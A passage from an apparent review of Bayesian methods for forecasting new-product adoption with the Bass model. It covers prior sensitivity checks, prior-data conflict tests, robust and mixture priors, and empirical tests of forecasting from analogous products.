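Few studies of adoption curves report how the forecast changes with the prior. Hoffreumon and Labhard, for example, checked this only informally. Kohli and colleagues compared two priors on 32 durables, and their comparison can serve as a sensitivity test, though they did not design it as one. The prior that included incubation time had a lower average error than the one that did not, by 6.3 percentage points with no sales data and by 7.0 points after four to eight years of sales. Adding those years of sales to either prior lowered the error by 4.7 to 5.4 points. The choice of prior thus mattered at least as much as the sales data, even in forecasts one to three years ahead.

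The choice of prior affects short forecasts more than the table for curve A suggests. Real sales of durables probably stray from the curve by more than 10%, which makes the data less informative. The two priors could also differ widely in p, since incubation time alone separates the dishwasher from the electric knife by a factor of about 70.

Van Everdingen and Aghina's forecasts of Internet access fit the pattern better. Three years ahead, they were sensitive to the starting value of q but hardly to that of the ceiling. That horizon was too short for the ceiling to matter much, so the result does not show that a long forecast would be equally insensitive to the ceiling's starting value.

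In *Forecasting from others' experience* (2020), Ramírez-Hassan and Montoya-Blandón used priors from similar markets to forecast sales of room air conditioners, BlackBerry devices and compressed natural gas. Their forecasts beat the alternatives when little or no sales history was available, which is also when they depend most on choosing the right markets.

*Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves* (2026), a study outside marketing, refitted the same data under altered priors and recorded the largest resulting change anywhere on the estimated curve, whose plateau was 1. The change shrank steadily as data arrived, but with 20 observations it was still between 0.035 and 0.066, depending on the type of curve. A different prior could therefore have moved the curve by several times the advantage of the paper's new method over its closest competitor, which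 was 0.010 at that point. Most adoption forecasts have far fewer than 20 observations.

### Checking the prior's influence

The simplest way to check how much the prior affects the forecast is to repeat the forecast under several defensible priors, such as one from experts, one from close analogues and one from all durables. *Bayesian Data Analysis in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2018) stresses that the purpose is to understand the model, and that the analyst should describe every justifiable analysis instead of picking one. According to *From priors to performance* (2026), the check matters even more when the prior comes from outside data, as it does with analogues.

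Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues automate part of this work in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (2021). They raise the prior to a power α, as the power prior does to an analogue's likelihood. For a normal prior, this keeps the centre and divides the standard deviation by √α, so α = 2 makes the prior 29% narrower and α = 0.5 makes it 41% wider. They usually don't need to run the model again, because they can weight each existing posterior draw by the prior density at that point raised to the power α − 1 and recalculate the results. They then do the same with the likelihood, which is like having more or less data.

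In the earlier example, the prior for q has a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the estimate from sales is 0.60 with a standard error of 0.30.

| Change | Posterior mean of q | Posterior SD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.095 |
| Prior twice as strong | 0.39 | 0.069 |
| Prior half as strong | 0.42 | 0.128 |
| Sales data twice as strong | 0.42 | 0.090 |

The width of the posterior follows the prior and hardly responds to the sales, which is a sign of weak data. If giving more weight to the prior and giving more weight to the data each move the estimate a long way, in opposite directions, the prior and the data probably conflict, meaning that the observed data would have been very unlikely under the prior.

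Kallioinen and colleagues raise the prior or the likelihood to a power α and summarise how much the posterior changes in one number. They treat 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a normal distribution, 0.05 corresponds to the mean shifting by about 0.3 standard deviations when α doubles. In a regression predicting body fat, the coefficient for wrist size scored 0.12 for sensitivity to the prior and 0.09 for sensitivity to the data. Wrist size varies little between people, which made the prior on its coefficient unintentionally narrow. Rescaling the prior removed the sensitivity and moved the estimate from −1.45 to −1.86.

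Power-scaling cannot move the centre of a prior, so a forecaster still needs to try priors with different centres. In a hierarchical model, the analyst should scale only the prior on the group, because also scaling the product level would change the product's parameters twice. Kallioinen and colleagues also advise against adjusting a prior until the warnings stop. If the prior expresses real knowledge, the right response to a warning may be to keep the prior and report the sensitivity.

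Another check is to compare the prior and posterior for each parameter. In the three-year example with everything estimated, the standard deviation of ln q falls from 0.30 to 0.19, while that of ln m falls only from 0.50 to 0.49. The sales data therefore added information about the speed of adoption but almost nothing about the size of the market.

Forecasters can check what a prior implies by simulating adoption curves from it before any sales data arrive. Suppose p has a median of 0.0015 and the same spread as in the 32 durables, and m has a median of 100,000 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on ln m. First-year sales then have a median of 150 and a 95% range from about 3 to 7,000. If a manager finds both ends of that range implausible, the manager knows something that the prior leaves out.

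### Testing for prior-data conflict

When the prior and the data's estimate are both roughly normal, the test needs only a z-score. *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) derives the p-value as

2 × [1 − Φ(|estimate − prior mean| / √(prior variance + squared standard error))]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the q example, the difference of 0.22 divided by √(0.01 + 0.09) is 0.70, and the p-value is 0.49. The sales estimate is well above the prior mean, but it is too imprecise to contradict it. For a technology that spreads as fast as the Internet in Sweden, judged against the four electronics products, the same calculation on ln q gives a p-value of about 0.001.

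Nott, Wang and colleagues measure conflict by how far the data move the forecaster's beliefs, in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016). Their procedure has three steps:

1. Calculate the distance between the prior and the actual posterior, using a standard measure such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
2. Simulate many data sets from the prior and calculate the same distance for each.
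3. Find the share of simulated data sets that moved the posterior at least as far as the real data did. A small share indicates conflict.

Conflict between the prior and the data can be checked for one parameter at a time and for each level of a hierarchical model. Nott and colleagues distinguish such conflict from a wrong model, which fits the data poorly whatever its parameter values. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) recommends checking the model first and the prior only if the model passes. A forecaster with three years of sales cannot follow that order, because the three-parameter Bass curve can usually be made to fit three points. An apparent conflict may then mean that the Bass curve is wrong for the product.

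The tests detect a wrong prior for m too late. If the prior is centred on 400,000 when the true potential is 100,000, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on ln m, the p-value in the example where q and p·m are also unknown is roughly 0.57 after three years and 0.055 after six. It would reach 0.006 with unlimited data. If the prior is centred on only twice the true potential, the p-value never falls below 0.17, because the true value is well inside the range the prior allowed. Passing the test after three years is therefore no evidence that the prior for m is right.

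*Using the Data Agreement Criterion to Rank Experts' Beliefs*, by Veen and colleagues, uses a related measure to compare several experts. The criterion divides the distance between an expert's prior and the data by the distance between a vague benchmark prior and the data, and a ratio below 1 counts as agreement. If the data imply a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, an expert's prior with mean 0.5 and variance 1 is at a distance of 0.125 and a benchmark with variance 900 is at 2.902, so the ratio is 0.043. The cutoff shifts with the choice of benchmark, but the ranking of the experts stays stable as long as the benchmark is vague enough for the data to dominate it. Three years of sales do not dominate any prior for m, so a firm could rank its experts' views of q quite early but would have to wait years to rank their views of m.

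### Priors that give way when they are wrong

A forecaster can also choose a heavy-tailed prior, like the Student t distribution used earlier for an unusually fast product, which loses influence when the data contradict it. A normal prior keeps its influence, as Gagnon explains in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021). When a normal prior and a normal likelihood disagree strongly, the posterior concentrates between them, on values that neither supports.

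How far the data override a conflicting prior depends on the prior's tails. Gagnon shows that a Student t prior only partly resolves the conflict, because a trace of the rejected information remains in the posterior. The trace matters little in large samples, but adoption forecasters do not have large samples. A log-Pareto-tailed normal prior matches the normal curve in its central 95% and has much heavier tails outside it. If its centre is wrong, the posterior eventually discards the prior altogether. Neither prior works when its centre is only moderately wrong but its width is far too small. Gagnon proposes constant tails for that case.

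All these priors give way to the data when the two conflict. This assumes, as Gagnon states, that the model is well specified and the data can be trusted. Early sales data often don't meet that standard. If a launch promotion doubled sales in the first two years, a heavy-tailed prior would let that temporary effect override sound knowledge about similar products.

If the prior was right, heavier tails make the forecast wider than necessary. With a normal prior on ln m centred on 100,000 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% interval for m before launch is about 38,000 to 266,000. With a Student t distribution of the same scale and four degrees of freedom, it is 25,000 to 400,000. Early sales will not narrow either interval much, so the firm's forecast would stay wider for years.

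A mixture prior adds a vague component to the informative one. Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues analyse the method for clinical trials in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025). If w is the prior weight of the informative component, the posterior odds on it are

[w / (1 − w)] × (probability of the data under the informative component / probability under the vague one)

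The table applies this to q. The informative component centres ln q on 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.25 and has a weight of 0.8. The vague component has the same centre. The sales estimate has a standard error of 0.30 on ln q and either agrees with the prior, at 0.38, or conflicts with it, at 1.25.

| Prior | 95% interval for q before launch | Weight of informative part after agreement | Weight after conflict | Estimate of q after conflict |
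|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative only | 0.23 to 0.62 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| With vague part, SD 1 | 0.12 to 1.20 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 1.03 |
| With vague part, SD 100 | No useful limits | 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.66 |

The mixture with a moderately vague component lets the estimate rise to 1.03 when the data conflict with the informative prior. When the data agree with that prior, the posterior standard deviation of ln q is only about 5% larger than with the informative prior alone. The main drawback of the mixture is that the interval for q is much wider before launch.

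The prior in the last row gives less protection against a wrong informative component, though it looks safer. A component with a standard deviation of 100 gives almost no probability to any actual result, so even a badly wrong informative component makes the data more probable. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. In an illustration by Ratta and colleagues with 50 control patients, a nearly flat component left all the weight on the historical data, however large the conflict. They show that a very wide component can work if its prior weight rises with its width. Here the prior odds on the informative component would have to fall from 4 to 1 to about 1 to 24. That may suit a trial, where the analysis waits for the data, but a firm needs a forecast before launch, and 96% of that forecast would come from the vague component.

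*Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) describes a rule that adds the vague component only if a conflict test fails, and gives it only as much weight as the test requires. The rule leaves the prior unchanged when it agrees with the data. But the forecaster uses the same sales data to choose the prior and to update it, so the posterior will look more certain than it should.

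None of these priors helps much with m in the early years. If the informative part has a standard deviation of 0.5 on ln m and the vague part 1.5, a starting weight of 0.8 on the informative part rises only to about 0.82 after three years on curve A, whether the sales indicate the prior's central value or a quarter of it. A forecaster who doubts the prior for m has to make it wider from the start.

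### Whether the posterior only restates the prior

Critics of Bayesian forecasting object that the prior biases the forecast and that, with so little data, the posterior merely restates it. Mikkola and colleagues link the rarity of elicited priors partly to a long tradition of avoiding strong subjective priors in pursuit of objectivity and transparent decisions. The critics are right about the eventual market, m, in the first few years. The optimist's expected m moves only from 175,000 to 173,000 in three years, so it would be misleading to present the second figure as a finding from the sales. The objection is much weaker for q and for next year's sales, which early data do inform.

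One reply is that classical fits make an equally strong assumption and hide it. There is good evidence that they hide assumptions. Van den Bulte and Lilien found that least squares often puts the ceiling close to the number of people who have already adopted, as a prior belief that the market is nearly full would. Maximum likelihood can hide an assumption in the upper bound on the ceiling m, which Baek and colleagues had to set in advance, using a figure such as the population of a region. With three years of sales slightly above curve A, the best-fitting m grows without limit, so the bound becomes the forecast even though nobody has to defend it as a belief about the product.

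"Equally strong" is an overstatement. A classical analyst who reports a proper interval for m, and not only the best-fitting value, does not claim that the market is nearly full. For curve A after three years, the interval would have practically no upper limit, which accurately reflects the sales data but is useless for deciding the size of a plant. An accurate early forecast of m has to draw on outside information, so the analyst can either state that information or decline to forecast.

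Defenders of priors also argue that a stated prior can be tested. This is a serious argument when the forecaster uses the same procedure for many products, but mostly not for a single product, where a prior for m that is four times too high still passes the conflict test after three years. If a firm's 95% intervals for m before launch contain the final figure for only half of its past products, the procedure is overconfident, and the firm can widen the next prior. Few firms have probably kept the records for this, but they can start at any time. A least-squares ceiling is harder to check this way because the assumption behind it changes with each product's data.

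The choice of prior matters only if it changes the decision. A plant that can make 12,000 units a year is large enough for curve A but far too small for curve B. After three years of sales, the optimist gives the large market a probability of 0.73 and the pessimist gives it 0.23. If a larger plant pays off whenever that probability exceeds 0.15, both would build it. If it pays off only above 0.5, only the optimist would build it. Three years of sales are then not enough to resolve the disagreement, and the firm would do better to pay for a survey of potential buyers or build a plant that it can extend later.

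## Tests of the forecasts against other methods

Three years of sales are not enough to tell whether a prior for m is right, but researchers can apply the same procedure to products whose sales are already on record and measure the errors. These tests show whether the outside information improves the forecasts and how large the remaining errors are.

### Priors from similar markets, with price and advertising

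Ramírez-Hassan and Montoya-Blandón took their priors from earlier, similar markets and applied them to the generalised Bass model, in which price and advertising speed up or slow down the curve. Lilien and colleagues credit this model to Bass, Krishnan and Jain (1994). It multiplies the Bass equation by a factor x(t):

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F) · x(t), with x(t) = 1 + c₁·(relative change in price) + c₂·(relative rise in advertising)

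The coefficient c₁ is negative, so a price cut raises x above 1. The market then moves along the same curve faster, and m stays the same. If c₁ is −2 and the price of curve A's product falls by 10% a year, x is 1.2 and sales peak after 5.2 years instead of 6.2.

An ordinary Bass curve would fit that product perfectly well, with p = 0.036 and q = 0.456 instead of 0.03 and 0.38. A forecaster who used those values for a new product with a steady price would expect the peak a year too early. The generalised model separates the effect of the price from p and q, but forecasting with it requires the new product's future prices and advertising. In their 2014 review, Goodwin and colleagues suggest estimating these effects from the analogue's data and subtracting them, so that a heavy launch promotion for the old product does not distort the forecast for the new one, though they knew of no study that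 had tried this.

Ramírez-Hassan and Montoya-Blandón tested the method in simulations and on room air conditioners, BlackBerry devices and compressed natural gas. They compared it with traditional estimation and other diffusion models, and claim an advantage only for products with little or no sales history.

The calculations for curve A give an idea of how long such an advantage can last. With 10% scatter, the standard error of ln m from sales alone is about 2.4 after three years, 0.8 after five and 0.5 after six. Adding a prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 reduces these to 0.49, 0.43 and 0.36. The prior therefore removes nearly half of the error after five years and about 30% after six, provided that its centre is no further from the true value than its width implies.

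The test covers only three products, and all of them had sales histories by the time of the study. Room air conditioners, for example, were among the eleven durables in Bass's 1969 paper. Knowing how a product's sales turned out may influence a researcher's choice of similar market, even unintentionally. Others can check whether different reasonable choices give similar results by using the code and data linked from *Publications*, Montoya-Blandón's online list of papers.

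### Compact discs in twelve countries

Bewley and Griffiths (2001), in *A Forecasting Comparison of Classical and Bayesian Methods for Modelling Logistic Diffusion*, compared the two approaches on yearly figures for the spread of music CDs in twelve countries. They used three variants of the logistic curve and took the median of the Bayesian predictive distribution as the point forecast. The Bayesian forecasts were more accurate, and their intervals matched the outcomes better in both width and asymmetry.

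The interval around an estimated ceiling should be asymmetric because the uncertainty is mainly upwards. Suppose CDs have 30% of a market and the best-fitting ceiling is 40%, plus or minus 25 points. The lower end of that interval is 15%, half the share CDs already have. A Bayesian interval built from simulated curves would start near 30% and extend much further upwards. The median is a sensible point forecast for such a lopsided distribution because a few very high curves hardly move it.

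The twelve series all cover CDs, so they provide less evidence than series for twelve products would. CDs succeeded, and a new format or a fall in player prices would have affected many of the countries at once. A method that happened to suit CDs could therefore forecast best in most of them. *The penetration of CDs in the sound recording market* (Bewley and Griffiths, 2003) uses the same CD data, with 12 model specifications and three sample sizes, to study how the assumed error and the number of parameters affect the estimated ceiling.

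### Twenty-one electronics products before launch

The largest test of forecasting by analogy measures how good data from similar products are as a basis for a prior, although the test itself is not Bayesian. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products*, used an industry database of American sales. They took 23 products launched before 1995 as analogues and estimated p and q from sales up to 1995. They then forecast the yearly sales of 21 later products, from caller ID devices to smartphones, and compared the forecasts with 210 yearly sales figures.

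They divided each error by the product's average yearly sales, because an error can be a very large percentage of the small sales in a launch year. On this scale, a forecast of zero sales in every year has an average error of 100%.

| Source of p and q | Average error | Without personal video recorders |
|---|---|---|
| Curve fitted to the product's own sales | 13.7% | 14.0% |
| Best single analogue, chosen in hindsight | 30.1% | 29.8% |
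| All 23 analogues, averaged | 53.3% | 50.5% |
| Five most similar analogues, averaged | 53.4% | 46.8% |
| Regression on product attributes | 53.8% | 51.0% |
| Three most similar analogues, weighted | 59.4% | 50.0% |
| Most similar analogue | 64.9% | 60.5% |
| Published average of 9 products, corrected for missing early years | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| One analogue at random | 69.3% | 66.1% |
| Published average of 13 products | 103.1% | 89.7% |

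The first two rows are benchmarks that no forecaster could achieve before launch. Even the analogue that turned out best for each product missed by 30%, so the products differed from all their predecessors.

The number of analogues mattered more than how they were chosen. The most similar analogue did not do significantly better than a random one, and the average of all 23 did about as well as the five most similar. The researchers found some evidence that similar analogues did slightly better than the average of all 23, but they advise caution because they made so many comparisons.

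When analogues were drawn at random, using more than five or six improved the forecasts little. The error in ln q from the average of k random analogues is proportional to √(1 + 1/k), the same factor that widened the prior built from four electronics products. The 1 under the root comes from the new product's own difference from the group, which more analogues cannot reduce. Going from one analogue to five reduces the error by 23%, and going from five to 23 reduces it by another 7%. The observed error in sales fell by 23% between one random analogue and all 23, close to the 28% that the formula gives for ln q. A Bayesian prior would not remove the error from the new product's own difference either, but its interval would show how large that error is.

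### Why similarity helped so little

Goodwin and colleagues measured similarity on 13 attributes, such as portability, usefulness to a small business, and the number of days a person on an average income would have to work to buy the product. They used every attribute whether or not it was related to p and q, so the irrelevant ones may have cancelled the benefit of the others.

The test also favoured the similarity methods. After most of the sales had taken place, the three researchers judged for themselves whether a product had been "highly useful/compelling" or had faced a substitute. The attributes even included each product's m, which they had estimated from its later sales. Similar analogues still barely beat random ones, which makes the negative result more convincing.

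The regression explained 63% of the variation in log p among the analogues and 84% of that in log q, but its forecasts were no better than a plain average. One reason is that q had risen, so the regression's forecasts of q were on average 0.26 below the values for the later products. Goodwin and colleagues put the rise at 0.485, but their equation gives that gap for a series with no observations. For a series of ten years, the average length among the 21 products, it gives about 0.28. They suggest using recent analogues or adjusting old ones for the trend. However, short series inflate q, so part of an apparent trend among recent products may come from the estimation.

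The published average of 13 consumer electronics products did slightly worse than a forecast of zero sales. This may be because research collections often leave out the slow first years, which makes p too high, because the histories were older, or because the researchers could not remove products with strange sales patterns. They found the same weakness in a larger set of 54 products from five groups, including farm equipment and medical equipment. After allowing for launch date, market size and the length of the series, p and q did not differ significantly between the groups. "Consumer electronics" may therefore be too broad a category to justify a narrow prior.

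### The market size that the test supplied

These errors don't include any error in estimating the market size, m, which is the hardest part of the forecast. Goodwin and colleagues assumed that a firm could estimate m from surveys or demographic data, and in place of such an estimate they used the m from a Bass curve fitted to each new product's actual sales. If a firm's m is 50% too high, its forecast will be 50% too high in every year, even with perfect p and q. That error is as large as the best methods in the table made with m known.

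The substitute for m may not have been right either. The smartphone curve fits seven years of sales from 2003 with an average error of 2.1%. But American smartphone sales kept growing for years after that, so the fitted m was almost certainly far too low despite the close fit.

The 53% error is similar to companies' errors without the method. Goodwin and colleagues cite a 1967 study by Tull in which 16 firms' forecasts for new consumer products missed by 49% on average. A 2002 survey by Kahn implies an error of about 60% for products that were new to the world. The comparison is loose because the studies used different measures. But the firms had to estimate the size of the market themselves, so the comparison gives no reason to think that forecasts from analogues are more accurate than managers' forecasts.

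Lilien and colleagues also recommend estimating the market potential, m, from data other than sales, such as a survey of long-term purchase intentions. In a 2014 review, Goodwin and colleagues found few adequate tests of such methods. Long forecasts take many years to check, and researchers cannot establish the exact market potential even afterward.

The review describes one promising Bayesian test, by Van Ittersum and Feinberg (2010). They asked students how likely they were to have bought a mobile phone with satellite positioning by several future dates, and smoothed the answers with a hierarchical model. The forecasts were accurate, but the test covered at most 24 months and had only eight data points, which were not independent. The model also stopped at 50% adoption. It forecast the share of students who would buy, so a firm would still need to know the size of the population that share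 applies to.

### Failures and forecasts made too late

All 23 analogues had at least five years of sales and fitted a sensible Bass curve. Goodwin and colleagues argue that a manager would also screen out odd products, but they acknowledge that selecting analogues this way favours successful products. Kohli and colleagues found a lower error with the prior (26.1%) than from sales alone (34.3%), but all 32 durables in their test were successes.

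Leaving failed products out of a test can make forecast errors look much smaller. Suppose, for example, that forecasts for successful products miss by 50%, and that 40% of launches fail and sell a fifth of the forecast. The error on each failure is then 400% of actual sales, and the average error over all launches is 190%. The errors in the published tests apply to products that succeed, so a firm choosing which products to launch needs a wider forecast range.

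Some tests also use information that would not have been available when the forecast was being made. The 2014 review makes this objection to the music-album study by Lee, Boatwright and Kamakura, in which sales of the earlier albums covered the same dates as sales of the albums to be forecast. A record company forecasting in the middle of that period would have had fewer complete sales histories and a less precise prior. The review makes the same objection to a study by Ilonen and colleagues that used similar countries to predict Internet and mobile phone use.

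A proper test sets a cutoff date, as Goodwin and colleagues did with 1995, and builds the prior only from data available by then. Many studies have done much less. According to the earlier paper by Goodwin and colleagues, a forecast of satellite television subscriptions that used cable television as the analogue could be checked against only five later observations. Lenk and Rao's hierarchical model, which was meant to work before the first sale, is among the methods that would benefit most from a proper test.

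### Forecasting at Intel and Sun

Companies can test a forecasting method on current products, before anyone knows the outcome. *Improving New-Product Forecasting at Intel Corporation* (Wu, Kempf and colleagues, 2010) describes a test of a Bayesian extension of the Bass model on one third of Intel's microprocessor products. The model combines forecasts from several diffusion curves, then updates the result with leading indicators, which are series that change before demand does. Compared with Intel's existing method, it reduced forecast errors by 33% and cut the time to prepare a forecast from three days to two hours. Wu and colleagues estimated the savings at $11.8 million over four months.

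Combining curves probably doesn't explain an improvement of that size. If many equally good forecasts have errors with a correlation of r, their average has a standard error √r times that of a single forecast. Cutting the standard error by a third would require a correlation as low as about 0.45. The errors of curves fitted to the same few sales figures are usually much more strongly correlated, and at a correlation of 0.9 averaging cuts the standard error by only 5%. Most of the improvement probably came from the leading indicators or from weaknesses in the old method.

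The result is strong evidence that the system helped Intel, but weaker evidence for Bayesian estimation itself, because a non-Bayesian model with the same indicators might have done as well. The four months of savings also concern short-term demand, and a maker of microprocessors can learn from many recent predecessors. A firm forecasting the eventual market for its first product must look further ahead and has no earlier products of its own to learn from.

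*A Bayesian Model for Sales Forecasting at Sun Microsystems* describes a system that replaced the computer maker's earlier process, which was based on forecasts by its sales force, marketing managers and sales partners. Managers knew that these judgements suffered from organisational distortions, but product lives were too short and demand too volatile for a purely statistical method. The new system therefore uses Bayesian methods to combine the judgements with statistical information. Its developers evaluated its accuracy and worked out how to fit it into the company's existing planning.

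Waikar's *How to Predict Demand for Your New Product* describes a method used at Dell that takes the shape of a new product's life-cycle curve from its predecessors. A planner then adjusts the curve by hand, for example to allow for a coming promotion. The method is not Bayesian, since no rule sets the weight given to the planner's adjustment, and it produces no probabilities for outcomes.

### Averaging forecasts instead of parameters

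Goodwin and colleagues averaged the p and q of several analogues to draw one curve, whereas *Bayesian Ensembles of Exponentially Smoothed Life-Cycle Forecasts* fits a separate model to the complete sales history of each comparable product. It gives every model's forecast the same weight before launch, then changes the weights by Bayesian updating as sales arrive, like the odds on curves A and B. Equal starting weights are consistent with the finding that similarity was a poor guide among electronics products.

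This approach has the advantage of keeping the disagreement between analogues in the forecast. If half the comparable products peaked in year 3 and half in year 8, the ensemble gives a substantial probability to each, while a curve with average parameters peaks in between. However, the ensemble can only weight life cycles that have already happened. If the new product is faster than all of them, the weight shifts to the fastest, and nearly all of it may end up there after a few good years. Products with complete histories also tend to be older, which matters if q has been rising.

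A test of an ensemble needs to score the whole distribution. One suitable measure is the pinball loss, which scores a forecast percentile. For the 75th percentile, the loss is 0.75 per unit when demand is above the forecast and 0.25 per unit when demand is below it. In the online appendices to the ensemble paper, Guo, Lichtendahl and Grushka-Cockayne relate this loss to the cost of stocking the wrong amount. Let C be the cost of a lost sale and D the cost of an unsold unit. The cost of a stocking error is then

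(C + D) × pinball loss at the percentile C/(C + D)

If a lost sale costs a firm $30 and an unsold unit costs $10, the firm should stock the 75th percentile of its demand forecast. Suppose that is 12,000 units. If demand is 10,000, the pinball loss at that percentile is 500 and the cost is $20,000. If demand is 15,000, the loss is 2,250 and the cost is $90,000. The firm would stock too little if the upper half of the forecast distribution were too narrow, even if the median were accurate.

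### Checking the intervals

The simplest check on forecast intervals is their coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. According to the 2014 review by Goodwin and colleagues, researchers almost always test only point forecasts. Exceptions include Bewley and Griffiths, Kuo and colleagues, Hoffreumon and Labhard, and van Everdingen and Aghina, whose intervals were too wide.

Measuring how often forecast intervals contain the outcome takes many products. If a method's 95% intervals contain the outcome only 80% of the time, all three outcomes in a test on three products would still fall inside about half the time. In a test on 20 products, 19 or more would fall inside only 7% of the time, compared with 74% for correct intervals. A test the size of Ramírez-Hassan and Montoya-Blandón's therefore cannot show whether intervals are reliable, however good the point forecasts are.

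Counting every year as a separate test exaggerates the evidence. If a forecast of q is too low, the sales forecast will probably be wrong in the same direction for several years in a row. With 210 yearly forecasts for 21 products and a correlation of 0.5 between errors for the same product, the test provides about as much evidence as 38 independent forecasts.

An interval from zero to the whole population always contains the outcome, so high coverage alone doesn't show that a method is good. Researchers should also report the width of the intervals, or use a score such as the pinball loss, which penalises both misses and needless width.

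Intervals that reflect the full uncertainty before launch will be very wide, and Goodwin and colleagues warn that managers may dismiss them as uninformative. The ends of a 95% interval also rarely coincide with a number that matters to the firm, such as its production capacity or break-even point. They think managers may find a full distribution more useful, though nobody has properly tested this. A manager can use the distribution to find, for example, the probability that peak demand will exceed 12,000 units a year. The firm can also check these probabilities over many launches. If it estimates about a 30% chance that demand will exceed capacity at each of 40 launches, that should happen at about 12.
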